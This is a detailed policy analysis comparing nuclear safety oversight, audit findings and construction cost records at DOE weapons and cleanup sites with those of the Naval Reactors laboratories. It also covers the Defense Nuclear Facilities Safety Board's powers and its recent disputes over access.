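In August 1988, operators at Savannah River had trouble restarting the P reactor. They didn't tell their managers or the department until the reactor shut itself down, according to GAO's *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-Reactor at Savannah River* (1988). The department also didn't learn of a small increase in power until the next day. It then ordered the contractor to keep the reactor shut down until it had dealt with the safety and communication problems. GAO argued that the department needed stronger management of its contractors and an independent body to review its nuclear operations.

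An overseer can learn from small faults only if operators report them and someone in the field office is assigned to look for them. Naval Reactors required its prototype crews to report even a wrongly pulled fuse. In December 1989, GAO judged Savannah River's programme for reporting unusual events ineffective, and recommended that the federal office there adopt written procedures for analysing the contractor's internal records so that significant events would reach headquarters.

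Westinghouse replaced DuPont as the contractor in April 1989 and proposed restarting three reactors between September 1990 and March 1991. By February 1991, the department expected the first to restart that summer and the second in early 1992, and it had decided to leave the P reactor on standby. The schedule slipped partly because the department had raised its standards, adding maintenance and restart requirements, and partly because the contractor had fallen behind on the original work. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1991) put the expected cost of restarting and operating the reactors at $3.2 billion over five years. The department and the contractor admitted that changing attitudes to safety might take longer than restarting the reactors. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1990) had recommended a plan with tasks and deadlines for changing them, but the department never adopted the recommendation.

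Even this comparison is imperfect, because DuPont had run the Savannah River reactors since the 1950s to make weapons material, while the prototypes were small and served mainly for training and testing. But the reactors' size and age do not explain why operators kept a problem from their managers.

### Safety documents at Los Alamos

The department's inspector general audited the safety bases at Los Alamos twice, five years apart. A safety basis is a facility's hazard analysis and controls. The department's nuclear safety rule, 10 CFR 830, requires the contractor to keep it up to date, and federal officials approve the documents.

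The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Nuclear Safety* (2010), based on an audit conducted from December 2008 to July 2010, found that 5 of the laboratory's 14 nuclear facilities lacked an up-to-date analysis that was fully in effect. In three cases, the old analysis dated from the mid to late 1990s, although the buildings and processes had changed since. In 2006 the laboratory planned to finish nearly all of the updates by fiscal 2007, but it revised the plan several times and missed the new dates as well.

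In 2009 the Safety Board pointed out that an earthquake could topple ignition sources inside the plutonium facility's glove boxes and start a fire, which the safety analysis in use had not considered. The laboratory then removed 11 tons of combustible material from the building. NNSA had approved an updated analysis in 2008 even though it didn't adequately control the risk of the most worrying accident, an earthquake followed by a fire. This was a defensible choice, since officials thought that such an earthquake was unlikely and that the other improvements shouldn't wait.

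The laboratory's records of its equipment were also poor. It stored plutonium in about 40 containers without knowing the pressure at which they would burst. At the same complex, 29 of the 351 files recording changes to critical safety equipment were unavailable, including 16 that had been lost. The auditors examined 11 such changes, and the laboratory couldn't show that it had properly tested six of them, including one to a fire suppression system.

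The federal office at Los Alamos was partly to blame because it had set no performance measures to make the contractor submit its updates. In 2008, another part of the department had inspected the laboratory and found that NNSA and this office had made little progress on oversight problems identified three years earlier.

NNSA and the contractor insisted that Los Alamos was safe. By June 2010 the laboratory had gone more than a year without losing a work day to a nuclear safety injury. The auditors agreed they had no evidence of a violation of 10 CFR 830, and the department's enforcement office had issued no violation notices for nuclear safety since the contractor took over in 2006. But a safety basis is supposed to prevent accidents that might happen once in decades, and a year without injuries is weak evidence about those.

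The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up on Nuclear Safety* (2015) found that Los Alamos had strengthened the plutonium building against earthquakes and created a board of managers to check important documents. However, major revisions were still unfinished at 3 of the 13 nuclear facilities it then had.

The process stalled at the laboratory's tritium facility. Los Alamos submitted a revised safety basis in 2007, 2009 and 2012, and each time the field office found faults in it. In April 2013 the office sent 453 comments and gave the laboratory 180 days to address 416 of them. Twenty-two months later, the office had received no replies. A field office official said other safety work had been more urgent. The facility had stopped processing tritium gas in July 2011, partly because its safety basis was deficient.

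The auditors also checked whether the laboratory had completed the corrections it recorded as complete. They found no evidence of completion for 11 of 98 corrective actions for high-risk problems at the plutonium facility, and none for 14 of 39 for lower-risk problems. The laboratory's own review concluded that 103 of 247 department comments marked as closed should be reopened.

In many of these cases, federal staff had noticed the fault but couldn't get the contractor to fix it. Los Alamos lacked qualified analysts, and its managers said they lacked money. The field office was short of people too, according to *Federal Nuclear Safety Oversight at LANL Remains Drastically Understaffed* (2016), by the advocacy group Nuclear Watch New Mexico. Citing a departmental review, the group reported that the office had funding for only 6 of at least 12 required facility representatives, the federal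 employees who monitor nuclear facilities day to day.

The difficulties went beyond nuclear safety documents and continued after the second audit. In *Issues Management at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2016), the DOE Office of Inspector General reviewed 196 issues that the laboratory had rated highly significant. It found that the laboratory's system for corrections didn't effectively stop problems from recurring, as Oswald reported in *New audit critical of Los Alamos lab management on fixing problems* (2016). The Department of Energy (2018) later found that the field office had sent back about a fifth of the laboratory's safety-basis submissions in each year from 2015 to 2017, which at least shows that the office was reading them critically.

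### The pause in plutonium work

In June 2013 the director of Los Alamos suspended the main work at the plutonium facility because of concerns about criticality, an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction. If workers put too much plutonium together, or arrange it in the wrong shape, a chain reaction can start and give anyone nearby a lethal dose of radiation. Specialists therefore calculate safe limits that workers must follow for every operation.

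An NNSA assessment found in 2005 that the facility relied on expert judgement without enough documentation or formal procedure. The laboratory wrote an improvement plan in 2006 but didn't complete it, partly because it lacked qualified staff to cover more than 400 operations. Departmental assessments in 2012 and 2013 found a serious shortage of criticality analysts and estimated that a fully capable programme was three to five years away. The director then stopped work because of what the laboratory's own reviews had found.

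The laboratory acted responsibly in pausing operations as a precaution, without waiting for an accident, but it did so eight years after federal assessors had identified the problem. In February 2015 the facility still hadn't fully resumed operations, and managers were aiming to do so by the end of fiscal 2016. The delay was affecting the weapons programme as well as safety, because this was the country's only fully capable plutonium facility.

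Problems with criticality limits continued under Triad, which took over in late 2018. In May 2023, NNSA issued the contractor a preliminary notice of violation for four incidents at the plutonium facility in 2021, some of which breached these limits.

### The drum that burst underground

The most expensive waste-handling failure at Los Alamos began with an error in a written procedure. The laboratory had old drums of nitrate salts left over from recovering plutonium. These salts supply oxygen to a fire, so mixing them with anything that can burn is dangerous. Workers had to soak up any liquid in the drums before the laboratory could send them to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the department's underground repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico.

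The technical advice was to use a mineral absorbent, such as clay cat litter. When the laboratory revised its procedure in 2012, it specified an organic litter instead. Workers followed the procedure and used a brand made from wheat. They also added an organic chemical to neutralise acidic liquid. The laboratory was in a hurry because the department had agreed with New Mexico to remove thousands of drums by June 2014.

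In December 2013, workers packed drum 68660 with this mixture of salts and fuel. The drum reached the repository in late January. On 14 February 2014, its contents heated up until the lid gave way, releasing plutonium and americium into the mine. An air monitor detected the radioactivity and the ventilation switched to filters, but a little contaminated air leaked past them to the surface. About 20 workers took in small amounts of radioactive material. The repository received no waste shipments for just over three years, which delayed disposal for sites across the country.

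Federal officials had several chances to prevent this. The Los Alamos field office could have made sure chemists reviewed the new procedure, and a competent reviewer would have noticed the word "organic". The department's Carlsbad office had to certify that incoming waste met the repository's rules, which prohibited waste that could ignite. The department's accident investigators concluded in 2015 that both offices had failed to ensure that the laboratory's repackaging procedures had suitable controls and a rigorous review. They also learned that workers had seen drums foam and smoke during repackaging, and that supervisors had told them to wait until it stopped. Under the naval rule on incident reports, the first such reaction would have required a written report that stayed open until someone explained the cause.

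The field office had been addressing a different hazard in the building where workers packed the drum. In 2011 it found problems with the fire sprinkler calculations and told the laboratory to resolve them in its next safety-basis update. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that Los Alamos submitted and revised these calculations in May and September 2013 and again in February and June 2014. Workers packed the drum between the September and February rounds. The sprinklers deserved attention, but years of correspondence about them did not stop workers from packing drums that could heat themselves.

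### Hanford's tanks and workers

Hanford stores more than 50 million gallons of waste from plutonium production in 177 underground tanks. Of these, 149 are older tanks with a single steel shell, and the department assumes that 67 of them have leaked. In August 1991, GAO published both its full report on the naval laboratories and *Hanford Single-Shell Tank Leaks Greater Than Estimated*.

Most of the leaking tanks date from the 1940s to the 1960s, so today's overseers inherited them. These overseers are responsible for knowing how much has leaked and for removing the waste, and both have proved difficult. Hanford later built 28 double-shell tanks to hold waste more safely. In 2012 the department confirmed that the inner shell of one was leaking, and the contractor eventually had to empty it. In 2021 the department announced that another of the old single-shell tanks was leaking into the soil.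 The naval laboratories also have old waste in the ground, but nothing on this scale, so the tanks reflect the history of plutonium production more than the quality of current oversight.

Hanford's treatment of its workers is a better test. For years, workers at the tank farms complained that chemical vapours made them ill. In 2014 an expert panel led by the Savannah River National Laboratory found that the site hadn't adequately measured the vapours and that brief, concentrated releases had probably harmed workers. The department settled a lawsuit over the vapours in 2018 and agreed to test better protection. Separately, 42 workers inhaled or swallowed radioactive material in 2017 during the demolition of a former plutonium plant, where contamination spread outside the controlled area. The doses were low, but the contractor had resumed work after a first release in June, and a second followed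 in December.

The asbestos problem at the naval laboratories in 1986 resembled the vapour problem at Hanford. In both cases, radiation was controlled more carefully than other hazards, and nobody could reconstruct how much the workers had inhaled. The cases differed mainly in how the sites responded. Knolls had rebuilt its asbestos controls within about four years, while Hanford's workers were complaining about vapours long before the 2014 panel.

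### Contractors who check themselves

In its August 2026 review, GAO asked whether Environmental Management can tell if the contractor assurance systems at its sites work. The review covered one cleanup contract each at Hanford, Los Alamos and the Idaho National Laboratory.

The Hanford and Idaho field offices had each declared their contractor's system effective. Neither had defined "effective" or set criteria for judging it, and GAO could not determine how they had reached that conclusion. The Los Alamos field office did not say whether its contractor's system was effective, but it listed several weaknesses.

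At Hanford, the Central Plateau Cleanup Company reviewed 33 of its most serious issues from 2022 and 2023 and found that it had closed 13 of them without enough documentation. The sample is so small that, even if the company chose the issues at random, the true share of serious issues closed this way could be anywhere from about a quarter to over half. The company deserves credit for finding this itself, but the field office had been relying on the company's system for handling these issues to show that problems were under control.

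Idaho had 15 radiological events in eight months, such as people ignoring boundaries or not wearing their radiation badges. Most happened during routine work. An official there pointed out that the system could look effective because it spotted the trend, or ineffective because it took 15 events to do so. There was no agreed definition of effectiveness.

N3B, the cleanup contractor at Los Alamos, discovered in 2023 that people at three nuclear facilities weren't properly qualified for their tasks, including handling nuclear materials. The resulting stop-work order delayed waste disposal and cleanup by 90 days. A review N3B commissioned the same year found that staff were reluctant to record problems and that managers pressed them to rate problems as minor. Yet the government's fee evaluation for 2023 praised N3B for improved participation in its assurance system.

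Headquarters officials were unaware of the run of events in Idaho and of the concerns about N3B's system. They tracked 64 issues across all cleanup sites for 2024 and 2025, while the Hanford contractor alone identified 2,734 in fiscal 2024. Headquarters is supposed to assess how well its field offices oversee contractors, but it hadn't carried out its scheduled assessments since 2020. Officials said they had used their limited staff to help the field offices instead. This may have been the best use of too few people, but it left nobody systematically checking the field offices' judgement.

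GAO's three contracts are not a representative sample, and they provide no direct evidence about NNSA's weapons work. However, a broader review by the department in 2024 had similar results. It covered about 4,000 issues at nine sites and found that contractors had managed a quarter of them inadequately. Four contractors had labelled hundreds of breaches of nuclear safety requirements as optional improvements, so they acted on them late or not at all.

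The naval laboratories also inspect themselves first, so self-inspection alone can't be the problem. In 1990, however, their federal overseers added hundreds of audits a year of their own. Environmental Management expects to rely more on its contractors' systems because it is short of staff, and its officials acknowledge that contractors have an interest in presenting favourable figures. No comparable outside audit has examined the naval laboratories' self-inspection since 2016, so their present system might also look worse if audited the same way.

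### One inspector general, two verdicts

The inspector general's audits of Los Alamos in 2010 and 2015 and of the naval laboratories in 2016 come closest to a direct comparison. The same office used the same regulation, 10 CFR 830, to examine the same kind of document, and found much worse results at Los Alamos.

The regulation, however, applied to Los Alamos but not to Naval Reactors. If it had applied to both, the auditors might have treated some of the gaps at Naval Reactors, such as the lack of a single process for handling new safety questions, as violations. Naval Reactors could also judge its own practices, while Los Alamos had to satisfy a federal field office that rejected some of its documents. Each rejection became evidence against the laboratory.

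The auditors also seem to have examined Los Alamos more closely. They spent about 19 months on the first audit there and two years on the second, compared with ten months on the naval one. At Los Alamos they counted missing test records and looked for proof to support corrections recorded as closed. At the naval laboratories they read audits and incident reports, but mostly compared policies with requirements, and they reported no similar count of corrections that lacked proof. They could therefore have missed some weaknesses at the naval laboratories.

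Writing a good safety basis is also harder at Los Alamos than for a prototype reactor. Los Alamos works with plutonium and tritium in forms that can burn, spill or escape into the air, and its plutonium facility alone had more than 400 operations for specialists to analyse. This difference in hazards could explain much of the delay in revising the laboratory's safety basis documents.

It doesn't account for the lost design files, the hundreds of unanswered comments or the corrections that staff closed without proof. Any laboratory could avoid these ordinary administrative failures, whatever it handles. They also had practical consequences, since safety problems stopped work at two Los Alamos facilities for years, while the naval auditors reported no such shutdown.

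The audits offer some evidence against the usual advice that better oversight requires performance measures. In 2010 the DOE Office of Inspector General criticised the lack of performance measures for safety documents at Los Alamos and recommended that the federal office create some. By 2015 the laboratory had performance measures for nuclear safety, but many of its old problems remained. In 2016 the inspector general noted that Naval Reactors had no specific measures for nuclear facility safety under the federal law on performance reporting, but did not recommend creating any.

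## The Safety Board and its exclusion from naval reactor facilities

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an outside body, advises on safety at the weapons sites, which have a worse safety record than the naval laboratories. The law keeps the Board out of the naval laboratories. Whether this suggests that outside regulation of nuclear sites does little good depends on how much power the Board has, why Congress kept it away from Naval Reactors, and who else inspects the naval sites.

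### Why Congress created the Board

For most of the Cold War, no outside regulator had authority over nuclear safety at the weapons sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed civilian reactors, but the Department of Energy wrote the safety rules for its own plants and judged whether its contractors followed them. The department also needed the plutonium and tritium those plants made, so it had a reason to keep them running.

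This arrangement lost support after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, which drew attention to the department's ageing production reactors. A National Academies committee examined them in 1987, found that the department relied too heavily on its contractors to identify safety problems, and recommended outside review. GAO made a similar argument in 1988 after the trouble at Savannah River's P reactor.

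Congress responded in the defence authorisation act of September 1988 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to advise the Secretary of Energy, who kept the final decision, rather than to regulate the weapons sites as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would. DNFSB's *Board Enabling Legislation*, which compiles the statute as of 2009, provides for five nuclear safety experts, appointed by the President with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to the same party, and none may work for the department or have a significant financial relationship with it or its contractors. According to GAO (2025), the Board is the only federal agency that independently checks whether the department adequately protects the public at about 100 defence nuclear facilities on 10 active sites.

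### What the Board may and may not do

Much of the Board's strength is its power to gather information. It can station inspectors at any defence nuclear facility, hold hearings, subpoena witnesses and documents, and investigate any event or practice that could harm public health. It also reviews the department's safety standards and the designs of new facilities. When it requires a report from the Secretary, the Secretary must provide one.

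The Board's recommendations aren't binding, but the Secretary of Energy must respond to each one in writing. The Board publishes the recommendation and invites public comment. The Secretary then has 45 days, or up to 90 with an extension, to accept or reject it. If the Secretary rejects any part, the Board must reaffirm or revise its recommendation. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, which goes to Congress with the reasons. If the Secretary accepts, the department must send the Board a plan for carrying it out within 90 days. The department should finish the work within a year of delivering the plan, or explain the delay to Congress. When the Board believes that a threat is imminent or severe, the President makes the decision instead.

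The Board can't fine a contractor, order it to change anything, or shut a building. It must consider whether its recommendations are technically and economically feasible, and its design reviews can't delay construction. Its functions don't include the safety of the weapons themselves.

Congress went further once, in December 1991, when it barred the Secretary from resuming plutonium work at Rocky Flats until the Board was satisfied with the department's response to three recommendations. This gave the Board a veto at one plant but left its general powers unchanged.

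When the Secretary rejects a recommendation, the Board can still require the department to report to it. In 2019 the Board made a formal recommendation about safety at Savannah River's tritium facilities, and the department rejected it. The Board was concerned that nearby workers could receive significant doses in an accident such as a fire after an earthquake. In October 2023 it used its binding power to demand an annual report and briefing on improvements to the facilities. In April 2026 the department missed the deadline for that year's report, according to a letter to the Secretary from DNFSB (2026).

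### A recommendation at Hanford

The Board's best-known investigation of safety culture concerned Hanford's waste treatment plant, which the department was building to turn tank waste into glass. In July 2010 Walter Tamosaitis, an engineering manager for the subcontractor URS, lost his post on the project shortly after he questioned whether the plant could mix its waste safely. He wrote to the Board, which interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents.

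The Board sent its findings to Secretary Steven Chu on 9 June 2011 as Recommendation 2011-1. It concluded that the behavior of department and contractor managers had discouraged people from reporting technical safety concerns. It asked Chu to put senior federal officials in charge of correcting this, to find out whether other sites had the same problem, and to support the Labor Department's inquiry into how URS had treated Tamosaitis.

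Chu accepted the recommendation within three weeks, but the department disputed the Board's description of the project. Its own safety office had visited in 2010 and reached a much milder conclusion. The same office went back after the recommendation and reported in January 2012 that some employees did fear retaliation. The department also assessed safety culture at other sites, as the Board had asked. A follow-up at Hanford in 2014 found that the problems persisted.

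The Board had no power to give Tamosaitis his job back, and URS dismissed him in 2013. The company settled his lawsuit for $4.1 million in 2015 without admitting that it had retaliated.

The case is good evidence that outside review can find what internal review misses. The department had examined the same project less than a year before the Board reported, but changed its assessment only after the Board had interviewed witnesses and published what they said. Repair was also slow and incomplete, since three years after the recommendation the department was still finding people who were reluctant to challenge their managers.

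An employee of the naval laboratories would have had fewer places to take a complaint. The person who complained about naval safety documents in 2015 went to the department's inspector general, who could audit the complaint but, unlike the Board, could not require the Secretary to respond publicly to a recommendation.

### Disputes over access

The Board depends on seeing what happens at the sites, and the department has twice tried to limit what it can see. In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which sharply limited the Board's access to contractors, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*. The order also allowed officials to withhold documents they considered preliminary, and it excluded workers at the sites from the "public" whose safety the Board was supposed to protect.

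The Board held a public hearing that summer. The deputy secretary of energy tried to reassure its members but did not convince them that the department intended to preserve their access. Nuclear Watch New Mexico called the order "likely illegal" because it conflicted with the 1988 law.

Congress sided with the Board. The original statute gave the Board "ready access" to the facilities, people and information it considered necessary, and the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020 strengthened this to "prompt and unfettered access". In 2021 Congress told the two agencies to write down how they would work together, and they signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022.

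The same act for fiscal 2020 created a different problem by stopping members, in most cases, from staying after their terms expired until a successor arrived. The Board lost its three-member quorum in early 2025 when Joyce Connery retired, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Acting Chair Summers enters home stretch*. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) reports that the Board had two members by August 2025. The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left on 18 October, at the end of his second term, as DNFSB (2025) announced. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, named Patricia Lee as the only remaining member.

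GAO warned that a one-member Board would lose the power to issue recommendations and hold hearings. In October 2025 The Spokesman-Review reported that this would happen by January, once the Board had gone a year without a quorum, and that the Board could then offer "only nonbinding advice". The Board's recommendations had never been binding, but it would lose the power to make the Secretary reply to them and explain any refusal to Congress. Board officials told GAO that the department might also take their technical letters less seriously.

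The department then quickly became less cooperative. In July 2025 DNFSB (2025) told Congress that the Secretary had denied none of its requests for information in the previous six months. A year later DNFSB (2026) reported eight explicit denials and called its access problems "the most significant in its history".

At least four of the eight denials concerned the Nevada National Security Site, where NNSA carries out experiments on nuclear materials that stop short of a chain reaction. NNSA stopped sending the Board regular safety reports and schedules from Nevada, then resumed with parts blacked out. It also refused to let the Board's staff observe meetings about upcoming experiments. At Y-12, it withdrew a weekly report, saying it contained preliminary information. At Pantex, NNSA had permanently exempted two projects from the safety-basis rule, and it refused to release the technical reviews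 behind the exemptions.

The Board also counted requests that went unanswered for a long time as denied. Officials had ignored its requests for a completed study of plutonium pit production and for draft changes to the department's radiation protection rules. One proposed change would remove the principle that doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. At Pantex, workers use electrical testers on nuclear explosives, where a stray current could be very dangerous. NNSA suspended its support for a review of these testers while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction.

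The legal dispute is about who decides what the Board needs. In a memorandum of 10 March 2026, senior NNSA and Environmental Management officials asserted that the Secretary may refuse access to matters outside the Board's jurisdiction. The Board replied that the law requires access to whatever "the Board considers necessary". Some career officials have also argued that the department need not respond while the Board lacks a quorum, though the duty to cooperate has no such condition.

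NNSA's position has some basis, because its sites contain many buildings that aren't defence nuclear facilities, and it said that some of the disputed meetings dealt largely with those. But if the department alone decides which information is relevant, the Board can review only the problems that the department chooses to show it. The main account of the dispute comes from the Board, which has an interest in defending its powers, although its letters quote many of NNSA's replies.

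As of 10 July 2026, Lee was the only member named on the Board's letterhead, and Chris Wright, the Secretary of Energy, had not answered her April letter. In November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that restrictions remained in Nevada. The Board's staff could still visit sites, read documents and write to the department, but the independent oversight Congress created in 1988 was weaker than at any time since the Board began work.

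### Why the law leaves out Naval Reactors

The Board's authority covers "defense nuclear facilities". The U.S. Code defines these as reactors and nuclear production plants that the Secretary of Energy controls and operates for national security, together with certain nuclear waste storage facilities. The definition excludes "any facility or activity covered by Executive Order No. 12344", the order that sets out the powers of the director of Naval Reactors. Without this exception, the prototype reactors would have qualified.

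The exclusion has been in the statute since 1988. The law gives no reason for it, but Congress's treatment of two other gaps in the Board's authority offers some clues. In 1988 Congress ordered the Board to study whether the department's non-defence facilities also needed independent oversight, a requirement preserved in a note to the U.S. Code, but it ordered no such study of the naval facilities. The original definition also left out the assembly and testing of nuclear explosives. Congress removed that exception in 1991 but kept the naval one.

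The reference to the executive order suggests that Congress was protecting an existing arrangement. It had written that order into law only four years earlier, and the order already made one director responsible for setting and enforcing reactor safety standards. A second body with its own opinions could have weakened that responsibility. Congress may also have trusted the programme because of its reputation, but it didn't make the exemption depend on performance, so the exemption would still apply if Naval Reactors were badly run.

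### The outsiders who inspect the naval laboratories

Naval Reactors is exempt from several other regulators as well, though the weapons sites share some of these exemptions.

| Outside body | Naval laboratories | Weapons sites |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Board | No authority | Advises and investigates |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Reviews designs when invited | No general licensing role |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Exempt, but Naval Reactors adopted its asbestos rules | The department mostly enforces its own rules |
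| Environmental Protection Agency and states | Binding rules and inspections | Binding rules and inspections |

Of the outside regulators, environmental agencies have the most authority over the naval laboratories. In 1990 New York issued Knolls's permits for water and air emissions, and the laboratory had to report regularly to the state on its emissions and what it dumped. The state was closing all its old landfills and refused to renew the permits for those at Knolls and Kesselring, so the laboratory had to submit closure plans. State health officials separately monitored the air near the sites and helped test the Mohawk River for radioactivity. However, GAO noted in 1991 that Naval Reactors had only recently allowed some of these agencies in, so their oversight can't explain the programme's earlier record.

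These agencies mainly examine what leaves a site or lies in its soil. They don't usually ask whether a reactor's emergency cooling would work or whether its operators understand it. Naval Reactors has voluntarily taken those questions to civilian nuclear regulators since the 1950s. Either the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission or its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the early prototype designs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later took over much of this work.

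A major modification to a prototype generally requires changes to its safety analysis report, which describes the reactor's systems and how they prevent or control accidents. Naval Reactors asks the commission to review these changes. In 1990 the commission was preparing to examine a modification to the core of a reactor at Kesselring. The commission had already persuaded Naval Reactors to modify another prototype. This suggests that Naval Reactors took the reviews seriously and wanted more than approval, since it could have cited its exemption instead of making the change.

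The laboratories also learned from failures at civilian plants. The commission issues bulletins about unreliable pumps, circuit breakers and other parts. Between January 1988 and August 1990, Bettis checked 360 of these documents and found 30 relevant to its own reactors. Reading so many to find so few that applied is a good sign that the laboratory took the warnings seriously.

The commission's deputy director for reactor regulation told GAO that Naval Reactors had kept up an active dialogue and had always monitored its reactors aggressively. This is useful testimony from an outside specialist, but the relationship he described depended on Naval Reactors' goodwill, and the commission did not inspect the daily operation of the prototypes.

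### Does the naval record show that outside regulation is unnecessary?

The naval record could support a reasonable case for abolishing the Safety Board. The naval laboratories have low radiation doses and good audits without a binding nuclear safety regulator, while auditors still find lost records and unfinished safety documents at the weapons sites after decades of Board oversight. On this view, safety depends on a competent owner who accepts responsibility, and an outside body may even make things worse because managers can substitute its approval for their own judgement.

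The dates don't fit the last part of this argument. Neither group had a binding outside regulator of nuclear safety before 1988, and their performance had already diverged by then. The Board had not yet begun work when the FBI raided Rocky Flats, and most of Hanford's leaking tanks were already decades old. The Board can't have caused the problems that led Congress to create it, so comparing the weapons sites it oversees with the naval sites it doesn't can't show whether its oversight helps or harms safety.

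The comparison of published faults is also biased because the Board's job is to look for problems at the weapons sites, and it publishes letters, recommendations and investigation reports about them. For example, after workers at Pantex complained about the quality of safety components for nuclear explosives, the Board investigated and in October 2025 sent the department 19 suggestions for improvement. A similar complaint at Bettis might lead to an equally thorough internal inquiry, but the public would probably never see it.

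This could distort the comparison a great deal. Suppose each group of sites had 200 serious faults a year, and outsiders published 50 of those at the weapons sites but only four of those at the naval laboratories. The weapons sites would look much more dangerous, although the two groups were equally safe. The real publication rates are unknown, so the number of critical reports about each group is weak evidence of their relative safety.

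But some of the evidence is less affected by this problem. In 1991 GAO had full access to classified records at the naval laboratories and found little wrong. Radiation doses follow a common standard. The worst failures at the weapons sites had consequences that would be hard to conceal anywhere, such as a repository that received no waste for three years. A comparable failure in the naval programme could stop the training of reactor crews, which the Navy would notice even if the public did not. Selective publication therefore probably exaggerates the contrast but is not the reason it exists. This conclusion is weaker for recent years, because no outside audit since 1991 has examined the naval laboratories as broadly.

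Naval Reactors also asked civilian regulators to criticise its designs and changed at least one as a result, though the law does not require it to keep doing so. Its experience suggests that a programme can run reactors safely without giving outsiders legal power over it, provided that its leaders keep asking for criticism and acting on it.

The programme's known lapses show where excluding the Board is risky. No federal workplace inspector could enforce the asbestos rules at Kesselring before the overexposure in 1986. Naval Reactors also left known gaps in its safety documents open for about six years. If the Board had formally recommended closing those gaps, the Secretary of Energy would have had to respond within 45 days, or 90 at most, and explain to Congress any work that took more than a year. That would have made the delay visible but not necessarily shorter, since Los Alamos took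 years over its own safety documents under the Board's oversight.

The naval experience therefore gives little reason to weaken the Board at the weapons sites. The naval laboratories could manage without it partly because Naval Reactors' own field offices inspected them closely, whereas Environmental Management's field offices rely heavily on contractors to check themselves.

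## Cost and schedule records for construction and cleanup

Naval Reactors' cost record is much weaker than its safety record. Its largest construction project has exceeded its budget by more, in both dollars and percentage, than any of the 16 major NNSA projects that had approved baselines in mid-2025. Naval Reactors has turned to Environmental Management to demolish its old reactor buildings, and Environmental Management expects the work to cost about a sixth of what Naval Reactors estimated.

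### What the high-risk designation covers

GAO listed the department's contract management as high-risk in 1990 because a record of poor oversight had left it vulnerable to waste, fraud and mismanagement. To leave the list, a programme must have committed leaders, enough people and money, a plan for correcting the problems, monitoring of that plan, and demonstrated progress. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), a review of NNSA's major projects, reports that in February 2025 NNSA fully met only the first of these five criteria and partly met the other four.

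One part of the Department of Energy, the Office of Science, which oversees ten research laboratories run by contractors, came off GAO's high-risk list in 2009. A year earlier, GAO had reported that frequent reviews by independent experts helped the office catch problems before they affected a project's cost or schedule. Contractor-run laboratories can therefore build things reasonably well under the same department that oversees the weapons laboratories.

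The list includes little about Naval Reactors. The program is part of NNSA, but GAO left its projects out of the main analysis in the 2026 review because Naval Reactors follows its own version of the department's project rules and doesn't report detailed figures to the same database. GAO gives the projects' costs only in an appendix.

### Overruns at the weapons sites

In 2023, NNSA's major projects with approved baselines were a combined $2.1 billion over budget and nine years late. By June 2025 they were $4.8 billion over budget and 30 years late. The 30 years is the sum of delays at 16 projects that are mostly running at the same time, an average of just under two years each. The 2023 and 2025 totals cover slightly different groups of projects, because five projects finished and three joined between the two dates.

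Two buildings at Y-12, both part of a new Uranium Processing Facility, account for almost 80 per cent of the extra cost and about 12 of the 30 years. In its documents, NNSA blamed the site contractor, which forecast costs badly and replanned so often that it obscured the project's progress. The contractor also left incentives and penalties out of important subcontracts, and suppliers delivered late. In its own analysis, NNSA found that officials learned of the problem late because oversight of the contractor was weak and the data were unreliable. For the other projects, officials cited poor management by the site contractors, poor work by their suppliers and subcontractors, and higher prices.

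The overruns have also affected other work at Y-12. The site must keep an old uranium building running until the new facility opens in 2034, and GAO found that NNSA had no comprehensive plan for doing so safely. In May 2025, NNSA paused another uranium project there because overruns elsewhere on the site had left it short of funds.

Six of the 16 projects still appeared to be on budget, but three of these were having their baselines reviewed and the other three had only just begun to report results. The combined cost of the remaining ten had grown by 52 per cent, and nine of them had already exceeded their cost baselines by more than 20 per cent. NNSA's internal target is to finish 90 per cent of its projects within 10 per cent of their cost baselines.

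The $4.8 billion also leaves out projects that don't have a baseline yet, and cost estimates for some of those have grown much faster. NNSA expected a lithium plant at Y-12 to cost at most $1.5 billion and now thinks it could cost more than $6 billion. The preliminary estimate for the main building of a plutonium pit factory at Savannah River was $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion. By its 2027 budget request, NNSA thought the factory could cost as much as $25 billion, according to GAO.

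### The naval spent fuel facility

Naval Reactors had only one major project with an approved baseline, a new building in Idaho for handling used fuel from submarines and aircraft carriers. The present facility dates from the 1950s and can't unload the long containers that have carried aircraft carrier fuel since 2016. In September 2018 Naval Reactors approved a budget of $1.69 billion for the new building and planned to finish it by June 2025. It now expects to spend $4.53 billion and finish in September 2031.

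The table compares this project with the two Y-12 buildings and with NNSA's 16 projects as a group. It shows growth from the original approved baseline to the June 2025 estimate, not adjusted for inflation.

| Project | Baseline | Estimate in June 2025 | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval spent fuel facility, Idaho | $1.69 billion | $4.53 billion | 169% | 75 months |
| Uranium Processing Facility, main building | $4.73 billion | $7.45 billion | 57% | 73 months |
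| Uranium Processing Facility, salvage building | $1.18 billion | $2.25 billion | 91% | 73 months |
| All 16 NNSA projects | $14.25 billion | $19.07 billion | 34% | 22 months on average |

The naval facility had a larger cost overrun ($2.85 billion), greater percentage cost growth and a longer delay than any NNSA project in the review. The highest cost growth among the NNSA projects was 97 per cent.

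Comparing Naval Reactors with the whole NNSA group is unfair to Naval Reactors, because several of NNSA's projects are too new for problems to have emerged. The two Y-12 buildings are a better match for the naval building, because they are also large nuclear facilities and NNSA approved their baselines in the same year, 2018. Their combined cost has grown by 64 per cent. All three buildings went through the same pandemic and inflation, so those can't explain why the naval building's cost grew so much more.

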